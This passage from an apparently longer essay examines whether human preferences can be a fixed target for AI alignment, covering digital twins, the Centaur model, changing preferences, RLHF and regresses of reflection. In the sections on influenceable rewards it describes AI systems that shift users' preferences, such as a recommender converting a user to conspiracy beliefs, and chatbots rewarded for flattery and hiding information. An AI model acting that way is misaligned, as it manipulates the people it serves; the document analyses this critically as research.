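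Ahn and colleagues could check whether human inconsistency explained the twins' failure, because one group of participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, and about 61% of the variation in the remaining deviations was stable from one occasion to the next. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. Very little came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific variation, while the twin recovered about 10%.

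These results look much worse than those from the General Social Survey, where the simulations clearly did better than guessing the most common answer. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. The General Social Survey asks mainly about attitudes and circumstances, which interviews and surveys also record. Similarly, in Ahn and colleagues' data, the twins recovered far more of what was particular to a person on ten questions about government policies than on the others. Newer models alone do not seem to solve the problem, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on the new studies.

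A twin that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate for a particular person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The models, which included GPT-4 and several smaller ones, did better for people near the middle of the range, and their predictions for people with very high or very low scores often stayed close to the middle. Peng and colleagues likewise found their twins more accurate for people with moderate political views, more education or higher incomes. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps by education and income when the model had both interviews and surveys, and these were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

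### Predicting choices in experiments

Digital twins mostly predict answers to separate questions. A strategy also specifies what a person would do after a long series of choices and results. Centaur, a model of human behaviour in psychology experiments, comes closer to predicting this. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The input is a written record of an experiment so far, including the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. The output is a probability for each possible next choice.

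A model's score for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the participant made. Lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive models |
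|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task with three options, a number absent from training | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

The first row shows how Centaur did on new people, and the others show how it did on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Its training helped in every case, which is good evidence that it learned more than a list of past results. But a logical reasoning experiment still has instructions and a few permitted answers, and a friendly AI would face choices much further from the training data.

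Other models have generalised less well. Ahn and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had trained on 170 social-science studies. Its predictions accounted for 7.6% of the variation in people's deviations from the average answer on those studies, but only 0.7% on 40 studies outside its training data. An ordinary model without this training accounted for 1.8% on the same 40 studies. Peng and colleagues also built digital twins on Centaur, and these did worse than their twins based on GPT-4.1.

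Predicting someone's next choice is also different from acting as she would. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the right one after that. She plays the left machine for 55 rounds, notices the change, and plays the right one for the last 45. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after her first. But a program that starts on the left machine and follows this rule never switches.

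Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder form of this problem when they ran Centaur on its own choices in such a game. It responded only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do. On another slot-machine task, which was in its training data, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left. For an AI acting on someone's behalf, running the model on its own choices is a more relevant test than predicting the next choice, because the AI's earlier actions would determine the situations it faced.

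Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows task instructions when it predicts people's choices. On four tasks where it had done especially well, they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. If Centaur followed instructions, this should have made its predictions useless, but it still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as how often people repeat a choice. It does make some use of the instructions, since it did better with the original ones.

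Imperfect predictions can still be useful to psychologists. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of human participants in fifty experiments, and found that theories developed from its simulated choices could also hold for people. This use only requires the simulation to resemble people in general.

### What a perfect score would leave open

A twin that predicted every choice a woman makes would also predict her mistakes.

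Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to be too rational. When questions had an objectively correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly even when the people they represented did not. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulated choices were also closer than people's own choices to the ones that earn the most money. Both are prediction errors, but they would have different consequences for someone who relied on the twin.

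Suppose the woman picks a phone contract with a low advertised price, overlooking a fee that makes it the more expensive of two. Her twin picks the cheaper contract and loses a point. She would switch if someone showed her the fee, so the twin's answer was the better guide to what she wanted. The next day she chooses the more expensive of two cafés because her brother works there. Her twin picks the cheaper one and loses another point, but this time it was wrong about what she wanted. Because both mismatches lower the score equally, training a twin to raise its score would teach it to copy both choices, including the one she would take back.

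Asking the questions again does not separate the cases either. If she overlooks the fee again two weeks later, her mistake counts as part of her stable signal. If she notices it, her first answer counts as noise, but so would a harmless change of mood about the café. Nesov called errors noise, but a retest measures only inconsistency, so it misses errors that people repeat.

The twin may not contain her reasons. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes much the same point about Centaur that Block made about his conversation machine. If Nesov was right that a person's preference depends on how she computes her behaviour, a map that matches her outputs by other means may have lost information about her preference.

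A perfect twin would still be valuable. An AI could use it to predict what the woman would choose if someone showed her the fee, without asking her, and could do the same for thousands of other choices. The AI would learn that she picks one contract before seeing the fee and the other after. The twin predicts both choices correctly, and both belong to the same strategy. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, someone still has to supply the premise that the second choice shows what she wants. That premise is easy to accept for a hidden fee, but harder to accept if the twin predicts that she would change her mind after an hour with a skilled salesman.

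## Whether changing preferences rule out a fixed object

Hunger, age and habit change what a person wants, and a skilled salesman can do so in an hour. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence of such changes from several fields. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often take the smaller one when it comes within reach. After a hard choice, they tend to value the chosen option more than before and the rejected one less. As they grow older, they care more about close relationships. If what a person wants keeps changing, a fixed object would seem to describe her preferences accurately only for a while.

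### Writing change into a fixed function

The formal reply is that a fixed rule can describe changing wants. A man wants breakfast at eight and doesn't want it at nine, because he has just eaten, but "breakfast when hungry" describes him at both times. More generally, let θ be a person's state of mind, including her tastes, moods and beliefs, and let R_θ(*s*, *a*) be the value she gives to action *a* in situation *s* when she is in that state. Now define

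V(*s*, θ, *a*) = R_θ(*s*, *a*).

Her tastes change whenever θ does, but V stays the same. If her current state of mind doesn't hold enough information, her whole history can replace it. Nesov's strategies already cover whole histories, including those in which the person has changed, so a ranking of strategies can stay fixed while her tastes change.

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used a version of this move to argue that economists should explain behaviour without supposing that tastes change. A woman might find opera dull at first and love it after a year of listening. In their account, she values music appreciation, which she produces from listening time and past experience. If an hour gives her 1 unit of appreciation at first and 3 units a year later, she has good reason to spend more evenings at the opera, although she values appreciation exactly as before. Only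 her experience has grown, which Stigler and Becker treated as a kind of capital.

The approach made economists look for causes they could study, such as prices, incomes and past consumption. But it doesn't settle whether someone should help the woman build up that capital. Stigler and Becker's consumer maximises her total enjoyment over time, so an hour of enjoyment counts equally before or after the change, apart from discounting. This equal weighting is a further assumption, and an AI could use the same description of her but weight the hours differently.

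*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any rule U that scores whole courses of events, including the changes in the person, there is an equivalent problem with a single unchanging reward function. The construction adds the entire history to the description of the current situation, then gives a reward of 0 at every step except the last, where the reward is U's score for that history. Changing preferences therefore don't rule out a fixed object, but constructing one this way requires having already chosen U.

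### Two weeks of reading or scrolling

Suppose a woman in state A values a week of reading at 10 and a week of scrolling through short videos at 2. A week of scrolling moves her to state B, where she values a week of scrolling at 25 and a week of reading at 3. Reading doesn't change her state. These four values and the rule for how her state changes completely describe her for this example, and the description never needs revising. An assistant has to choose for her between two weeks of reading and two weeks of scrolling.

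| Who scores the weeks | Reading twice | Scrolling twice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| B | 3 + 3 = 6 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| The self of each moment | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 + 25 = 27 |

Reading wins by 16 by A's standards, and scrolling wins by 44 by B's. If we value each week by the standards of whoever lives through it, scrolling wins by 7. The same fixed description is compatible with all three results.

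The bottom row also depends on how much a unit on B's scale is worth on A's, which we can't work out from the woman's choices. If we divide B's values by ten, scrolling is worth 2.5 to her and reading 0.3. B would still make the same choices, including between gambles, because the relative sizes of the gaps between her values are the same. But the total for scrolling twice is now 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, so reading has the higher total. Someone therefore has to decide how the two scales compare before adding A's week to B's.

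The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. With equal weights, reading twice scores 13 and scrolling twice scores 27. Reading wins only if A's weight is above 11/15, or about 73%. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward, but point out that nobody has said how to choose the weights when a person makes a series of decisions. If she reconsiders them each time, even reasonable weights could lead her to make plans and then abandon them.

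### A model in which an AI can influence rewards

Carroll and colleagues built a model for such cases, called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some situation *s* and the person is in some state of mind θ. The AI takes an action *a*, and the probabilities of the next situation and the next state of mind both depend on *s*, θ and *a*. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps that occur while the person is in another state of mind, so A can score B's weeks. If one strategy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should follow it. Otherwise, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to choose an objective that determines which of the person's selves count.

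They compare eight objectives. The table applies each one to the choice between reading twice and scrolling twice, assuming the woman would read if the AI left her alone.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Better plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her self at each step | Scrolling, 27 to 20 | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The self with which each plan ends | Scrolling, 50 to 20 | Ignores all her earlier selves |
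| Initial reward | Her self at the start | Reading, 20 to 4 | Can lock her into her present wants |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | Reading, 20 to 4 | Gives no credit for helping her to change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her self at each step, but the AI may not alter how she changes | Reading, because scrolling would alter her | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
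| Myopic reward | Her present self, one step ahead | Reading, 10 to 2 each week | Less capable, and still open to quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self she could become must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Reading | May leave only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over long periods come close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In one example, such a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob gives 10 to each step in which the system leaves him alone, and −100 to the first conspiracy theory. That theory makes him a believer, and he then gives 100 to each further one. Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20 and converting him totals 0, but over three steps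 the totals are 30 and 100, so the system converts him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will bring the change about. The woman's case fits this pattern. Over *n* weeks, reading gives 10*n* and scrolling gives 2 + 25(*n* − 1), so reading gives more reward over one week, but scrolling gives more over any longer period.

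Shorter planning periods don't remove the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer planning periods.

Ignoring every later change doesn't remove it either. If the assistant first meets the woman when she is already B, initial reward favours scrolling by 50 to 6, and the assistant would try to turn her back into B if she ever recovered her taste for reading. Initial reward can even lead an AI to change a person so that they no longer have the preferences the AI serves. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there,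 however miserable he became.

Most people would say that Bob's original self should count and the believer's should not. In another case, Diana is tired and lying on the couch with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy, she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same numbers as Bob's, but here many people would side with the later self. An objective that depends only on the numbers can't treat the two cases differently. To do that, an AI would need information about what makes one change an improvement and the other a corruption, and the reward functions don't contain it.

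Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their examples are tiny, but they are enough to show that an objective can fail. The model assumes the AI already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, so better knowledge of her stated preferences would not remove the ambiguity. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help each other acceptably without any theory of which self counts.

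### What training on comparisons assumes

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model and have no date attached, so the method treats all the comparisons as evidence of a single unchanging preference.

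Suppose a woman chooses option X over option Y in nine comparisons out of ten on Monday, and in one out of ten on Friday. From Monday's answers alone, the model would score X ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2. From Friday's, it would score Y ahead by the same amount. Over both days she chose each option ten times, so the model gives X and Y equal scores, as if she were indifferent, though she wasn't on either day. Someone who tossed a coin each time would probably produce very similar totals, although his preference never changed and he may have had none.

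The AI may keep optimising the scores for months after they are fixed. If the scores come from what a person wanted before the AI affected her, this resembles optimising initial reward. Retraining at intervals doesn't necessarily help, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay in it.

The comparisons can also come too late, because a person who compares two answers has already read both, and either may have influenced her judgement. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, since the chatbot is rewarded for anything that leaves the reader approving, including flattery, sounding authoritative and hiding information.

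### Changing decisions about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much moral preferences change within two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients on random sides to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

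For each repeated choice, the researchers counted how often a person departed from her most common answer. On average, people did so between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The rate was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the features were more evenly divided. These figures understate how often two answers conflict, since someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, at random, contradicts herself in 32% of pairs of answers.

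The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models across sessions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. This suggests some drift, but most of the inconsistency probably had other causes. As with the retests of survey answers, the repeated choices can't show whether a new answer is a slip or a change of mind.

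Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median by the consistency of their repeated answers and by the agreement between their session models. On both measures together, 147 people were consistently in the stable half and 153 were consistently in the unstable half. The stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been getting tired, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the researchers conclude that records of choices are not enough and that people also need to give their reasons.

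The distinction affects how well an AI can predict people. Models each trained on one person's answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Noise could explain that gap, since random answers are hard to predict at any time. But in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since training. Steady noise would not cause that growth, although increasing carelessness might. The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, so the study provides little evidence about how people's values change over decades.

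Engineers can handle a real change of mind by giving recent choices more weight, and random errors by making training robust to them. Each method does harm when used for the other problem. Giving more weight to a tired participant's recent answers, for example, would make the AI copy the mistakes she made because she was tired.

### Nesov's unmodifiable preference

Nesov rejected the idea that a preference is something to be modified. In a LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai said he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and asked how he could find out except by listening to arguments. Another user replied that an agent with goals should never ask others to change its goals. Nesov thought that an argument may pull someone away from her original preference, which is bad by that preference's standard, but that refusing to listen may be worse, because she may never find out what she wants.

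He compared a good argument to a proof, which helps someone work out something she was already interested in without changing it. He thought there would always be something we don't know about our own preference, as with any definition whose consequences nobody has fully worked out. On his view, our beliefs and feelings change over a lifetime, including our beliefs about what we prefer, but the preference itself does not. A woman who takes to scrolling has new feelings rather than a new preference, and her preference already determines how much those feelings should count.

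The other user objected that human preferences are not separate from the rest of the mind. A designer can build an agent that stores its preferences in one component and change that component while everything else stays the same. In a person, hunger, tiredness or a pleasant memory may affect the outcome of a debate about morality. If no part of her is the preference, it is unclear what it would mean for everything *except* her preference to change. Nesov left the conversation at about this point because the user kept talking about changing preferences.

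The case is even harder for Nesov if knowledge makes no difference. Suppose A and B are both rested and know all the relevant facts, but A still scores the two plans at 20 and 4, and B at 6 and 50. No mistaken belief or passing mood explains their disagreement. Nesov could say that A and B are then two agents with two preferences, and that the AI should keep the preference it started with. That is consistent, and he did want a friendly AI to stop preference from drifting. But then the outcome depends on when the designer arrives. A designer who arrived one week later would fix B's preference instead of A's, much as the answer in Wei Dai's master-slave model depended on when the AI examined the slave.

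His view fits many ordinary changes in preference well. A customer who switches phone contracts when she learns of a hidden fee wanted the cheaper contract all along. The view fits less well when a person comes to care about something new and no fact she has learned explains why.

### The path of change as the target

Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences change and argue that we should judge an AI by how it affects the change. In their model, a person's preferences at any time have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI's actions, and the way its designers present information and choices, influence how these layers develop together with her beliefs and the world. The AI tries to improve her well-being over the whole course of this development, within limits that Kanwal and Tran call *meta-preferences*.

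There are five of these limits. The AI may not cause too much conflict between the layers, and the person must not reject the path when she looks back on it from the end. Factual errors that shape her preferences may not grow. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It must also limit its influence. Let Δ_t be the distance between her expected preferences at time *t* and what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Then

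Δ_t ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ_t ≤ *B* in total.

Suppose the distance from A to B is 1 and δ is 0.3. The assistant is not allowed to give the woman a week of scrolling, because this would move her by 1 in a single step, which is more than δ. It could still try to move her slowly, but it would eventually use up the budget for the total. If that budget is 2, even a lasting shift of 0.1 uses it up in 20 weeks.

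The limit on influence is the main safeguard here, because the test of looking back would allow the change. After two weeks of scrolling, the judge is B, who prefers what happened by 50 to 6. But the limit measures only how far a person moves, so a lasting love of reading counts against it just as a lasting love of scrolling does. A different baseline can help. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, but someone has to decide which baseline suits which case. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if a person's existing path includes addiction or discrimination, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

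Making the path the target also doesn't rule out a fixed object. Once someone has filled in the numbers, the five limits are a fixed rule for sorting strategies into permitted and forbidden ones. A's own ranking of strategies might already put slow changes that she can follow and question above sudden ones. Kanwal and Tran's proposal conflicts with a fixed snapshot of what someone likes today, which covers much less than a ranking of strategies.

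Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine what such snapshots could do to a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. In their model, a person's values V move towards the values E that best fit current conditions, at a rate *w*. Her assistant keeps a running estimate M of her values, updates it at a rate λ, and pulls her back towards it with strength α. If we leave out other people's influence and random exploration, and suppose that conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the equations imply that her values trail behind E by

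(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

With *v* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, she trails by 2 without an assistant. If her assistant has α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, she trails by 8. So an assistant that relies on an old picture of her can hold her back, and one that learns faster does less harm. But the model includes E, a set of values that counts as best for the time, and nobody has such a standard for choosing between A and B.

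### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Micah Carroll also co-wrote, rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that preferences can't guide an AI with a wide range of tasks because they change and depend on context. Instead, it argues, an AI should meet standards that suit its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a personal AI, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

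Carroll and colleagues give an example that shows the appeal of this approach. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant must satisfy her preferences, it has to decide whether her earlier or later preference counts. A standard for assistants could specify how to treat such instructions, for example by letting users cancel them after a day's delay. Casinos that let gamblers ban themselves have similar rules. Such rules work without a theory of which self is the real one, and everyone can know them in advance.

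But the people negotiating the standard still have to decide how long the delay should be, and they will use their own preferences, which also change. Someone who has just given up fast food may want a month's delay, while someone who has just started eating it again may want an hour. If AI assistants have already influenced what the negotiators want, we can doubt their agreement for the same reason we can doubt B's approval of scrolling.

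A standard for a role can also take the form of a fixed object. Carroll and colleagues point out that reward functions can express any desired behaviour, including norms, as long as they may depend on the whole history. The disagreement is about where the content should come from. Negotiated standards are a good source for familiar roles, in which people know roughly what can go wrong. A friendly AI that acts for many years would face situations that no negotiator had considered, and it would then need some way to work out what the negotiators would have agreed to.

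## Where the definition of preference regresses

If preference is defined as what people would agree to, or would want on reflection, someone also has to define the process of agreement or reflection. If that definition depends on yet another process, and so on, the result is a *regress*. Wei Dai thought Nesov's April 2010 proposal might contain one.

### The exchange of April 2010

Besides his doubt about the nature of reality, Wei Dai raised one other problem. A ranking extracted from a person's program could mix her true preferences with the effects of limited computing power and faults in her brain, and Nesov had not explained how to separate the preferences from these effects.

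Nesov had reached an answer about faults a few days earlier. People care about consequences in the world, and the hardware that carries out their decisions affects those consequences. A person's ranking should therefore already favour strategies that keep the hardware in order, and an AI with the same ranking would maintain its own hardware. This works for faults that develop later, but not for faults that were in the person from the start. If a brain injury made the caretaker put "negate" at the top of her ranking, an AI with that ranking would maintain the hardware it used to keep her room dark at night.

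Nesov's answer on the nature of reality was that Wei Dai's process of discovery would itself define his preference. Wei Dai then asked how anyone would be better off, since the AI would seem to contain exact simulations of us, who would have to build another AI to work out their preferences, and so on. He said he was probably missing something, but that it looked "a lot like passing the recursive buck".

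The worry is reasonable if we take Nesov's remark about processes literally. Suppose Wei Dai plans to find out what he wants by building a friendly AI and asking it. If that plan defines his preference, then the AI's goal is whatever he would learn from an AI whose goal is whatever he would learn from an AI, and so on without end.

Nesov answered that the AI would look for the best strategy according to a given preference rather than do what a person does. It would be better at finding such a strategy than a person, and even if it were not, it would have to avoid *value drift*, a change in what an agent values that it would not endorse beforehand. He saw a benefit in keeping the problem fixed while the AI works on it, perhaps for ever, and in having a capable agent protect the preference against rivals, including a humanity whose own values have drifted. He also considered copying a person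 pointless, because a strategy does not define a preference. Since he had never described a way to extract preference from a person, he did not see where the regress was.

This settles the question about copying. A lamp device that holds the caretaker's ranking can find "copy" at the top and switch the lamp on when it gets dark, without simulating a caretaker who builds devices. But the regress remains, because nobody has proposed a method for extracting preference. Nesov also held that nobody should build a friendly AI without an exact and complete definition of preference, but he did not know how to get one, and his reply only describes what happens after that step. The closest he came to an extraction method was his remark that a process of discovery defines preference, and Wei Dai's question applies directly to that remark.

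Wei Dai later asked why extracting a ranking should be easier than writing preferences down by hand. Nesov thought human values are too complex to write down. Wei Dai accepted that they are complex, but imagined someone with the full range of human values who would give up everything else to fill the universe with pleasure. An AI with that one simple goal would suit this person perfectly, and Wei Dai suggested that people might be like that. Nesov asked how anyone would know that a simplified definition was good enough. He argued that checking it would take a more precise judge of values than a human being, and that anyone who had such a judge would not need the simplification.

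### Delegation, correction and circularity

Wei Dai's original question was about delegation. Suppose that the lamp device has to follow whatever ranking a simulated caretaker would choose, and that the simulated caretaker would leave the choice to a device of her own. If *v*₀ is the ranking the real device needs, *v*₁ the one that the simulated device needs, and so on, then

*v*₀ = *v*₁ = *v*₂ = …

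Any of the 24 rankings satisfies this, so it gives the device no guidance. If one caretaker, at any level of simulation, chose a ranking herself, her choice would determine the ranking for everyone above her. But exact simulations in the same situation do the same thing, so if one delegates, they all do. To end the chain, a designer has to change the situation, for example by giving the simulated caretaker no device to consult.

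Nesov's demand for a more precise judge leads to a regress of correction. Any method for removing mistakes from a person's preferences needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and that standard may itself be mistaken. The person's own *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which preferences to have or how to settle conflicts among them, are an obvious source for the standard, but they can be mistaken too. A man who grew up in a cult, for example, may firmly believe that he should suppress every doubt about its leader. When Armstrong proposed using each person's meta-preferences to combine the rest of their preferences, Wei Dai objected that many people seem to have terrible ones. Armstrong answered that he would then give more weight to the ordinary preferences. That might help the man in the cult, whose ordinary preferences include seeing the sister he misses, but someone would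 still need a standard for telling which meta-preferences are terrible.

Nesov's distinction between given and correct answers can also lead to circular definitions. If a person's correct answer is the one that fits her preference, and her preference is the ranking made up of her correct answers, then each definition depends on the other. More facts about her don't help, because neither definition determines which facts matter.

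Some circular definitions are harmless, however. The equation *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.3 has *x* on both sides but still defines a number, because 0.6 is its only solution. Every number satisfies *x* = *x*, so that equation defines nothing. Similarly, a chain of corrections that could go on forever is harmless if further corrections eventually stop making a difference.

### When reflection settles

Suppose a woman gives an animal's pain some weight *p* between 0 and 1, where 0 means it doesn't matter and 1 means it matters as much as the same pain in a human. Let F(*p*) be the weight she would endorse after reflecting for a while, starting from *p*. She can then reflect again, starting from F(*p*). A *fixed point* is a weight that reflection leaves unchanged, so that F(*p*) = *p*. Three simple rules for F lead to very different results.

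| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.525 | Approaches 0.6 |
| F(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | Approaches 0.6 |
| F(*p*) = *p*² | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 | Approaches 0 |
| F(*p*) = *p*² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| F(*p*) = 1 − *p* | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Alternates for ever |

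Under F(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 0.3, each round halves her distance from 0.6. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains, so it hardly matters where she started or exactly when she stops. An AI could solve *p* = 0.5*p* + 0.3 and take 0.6 as her considered view without simulating endless reflection. More generally, any rule that always shrinks the distance between two starting points by at least some fixed proportion has exactly one fixed point, and every starting point leads to it.

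Under F(*p*) = *p*², both 0 and 1 are fixed points, and where a person starts determines which one she approaches. A woman who starts at exactly 1 stays there, but if she starts at 0.99, she falls to 0.53 after six rounds and below 0.0001 after ten. A small error in measuring her present view could therefore reverse the AI's conclusion about her considered view.

Under F(*p*) = 1 − *p*, she swings from one view to the other, perhaps because she mainly sees the faults of whichever view she holds. This rule also has a fixed point, at 0.5, but she reaches it only if she starts there. Every continuous rule that keeps *p* between 0 and 1 has at least one fixed point. A proof that a stable preference exists therefore doesn't show that a person would reach it, or would reach that one rather than another.

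### Choosing how to reflect

In these examples we already knew F, but a real person could reflect in many ways. Suppose F(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 0.3 describes the effect of the woman spending a month reading philosophy, and G(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 0.1 the effect of a month working on farms. Each process converges when repeated, but reading leads her to 0.6 and farm work leads her to 0.2. If she alternates between them, she eventually moves between about 0.47 after each month of reading and 0.33 after each month of farm work.

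She might reflect on which method is better, but she would need a method for that too. After enough reading she may be sure that reading is the right way to think about animals, and after enough farm work she may be sure that only people who know animals should judge. Either method may lead her to endorse that same method, so the choice between 0.6 and 0.2 remains open. Fixed-point mathematics can show where a method leads but doesn't determine which method she should use.

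Kanwal and Tran had to make a choice of this kind when they required that a person not reject the path she has taken. For simplicity, they judge this by her preferences at a single end time T, though they note that one could instead require her approval over a period, or add up her later regrets with a discount. The woman who alternates would be judged by a weight of 0.2 if T came after ten rounds and 0.8 if it came after eleven. If she had to approve of one weight throughout both rounds, neither weight would qualify.

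*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values define no unique, unchanging target, and that people should call an AI aligned only relative to a specified, testable target. Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are all candidates, and they differ. Specifying the target makes the claim "this AI is aligned" much clearer. Engineers could test whether an AI follows F or G, but they would still need a reason to prefer one of them.

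### Desires about desires

Philosophers encountered the regress of correction in the theory of free will. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed that the ability to want to have certain desires and not others makes someone a person. An addict may want the drug and also want that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt thought that if the addict takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will, because he identifies with the *higher-order* desire, the one about his other desires.

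Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is still only a desire. If the addict can be a helpless bystander to his craving, he can also be a bystander to his wish to be rid of it, which he may have absorbed from his parents. Adding a third desire that approves of the second repeats the problem. Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and written that a person can end it by a decisive commitment, which "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson thought this was an arbitrary refusal to go further. In Watson's own account, a person identifies with what she judges worth having, which need not be what she most wants at any level.

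Frankfurt replied in 1987 with an example from arithmetic. Someone adds up a column of figures and checks the result. He could check the check, and so on forever, but he stops once he is confident that every further check would give the same answer. Stopping there isn't arbitrary, because he has a reason for that confidence. A person who commits herself to a desire without reservation can likewise believe that no further reflection would change her mind.

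The reply works for rules like 0.5*p* + 0.3, where someone who has reached 0.6 is right to expect no further change. It shows that stopping can be reasonable even when one could continue. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it, and the checks are evidence of that answer. The woman who reads and the woman who farms disagree, yet each can truthfully say that more of the same reflection would not change her mind. The man in the cult may be able to say so too. Watson's alternative has a similar difficulty, since people can also be wrong about what is worth having.

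### Deciding how to decide

Economists face a similar regress. If finding the best action takes effort, a sensible agent weighs the effort of thinking against the benefit. But finding the best way to think also takes effort, and so does working out how to find it. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory.

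In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs, but she may not be able to work out whether the number is prime. She could test it on a computer, if she knew which method to use and how long it would take, or she could first buy a book about such methods. Let D₀ be the set of her two actions. D₁ adds every procedure for reducing her uncertainty about them before she acts. She is also uncertain about these procedures, so D₂ adds ways of investigating them, and so on.

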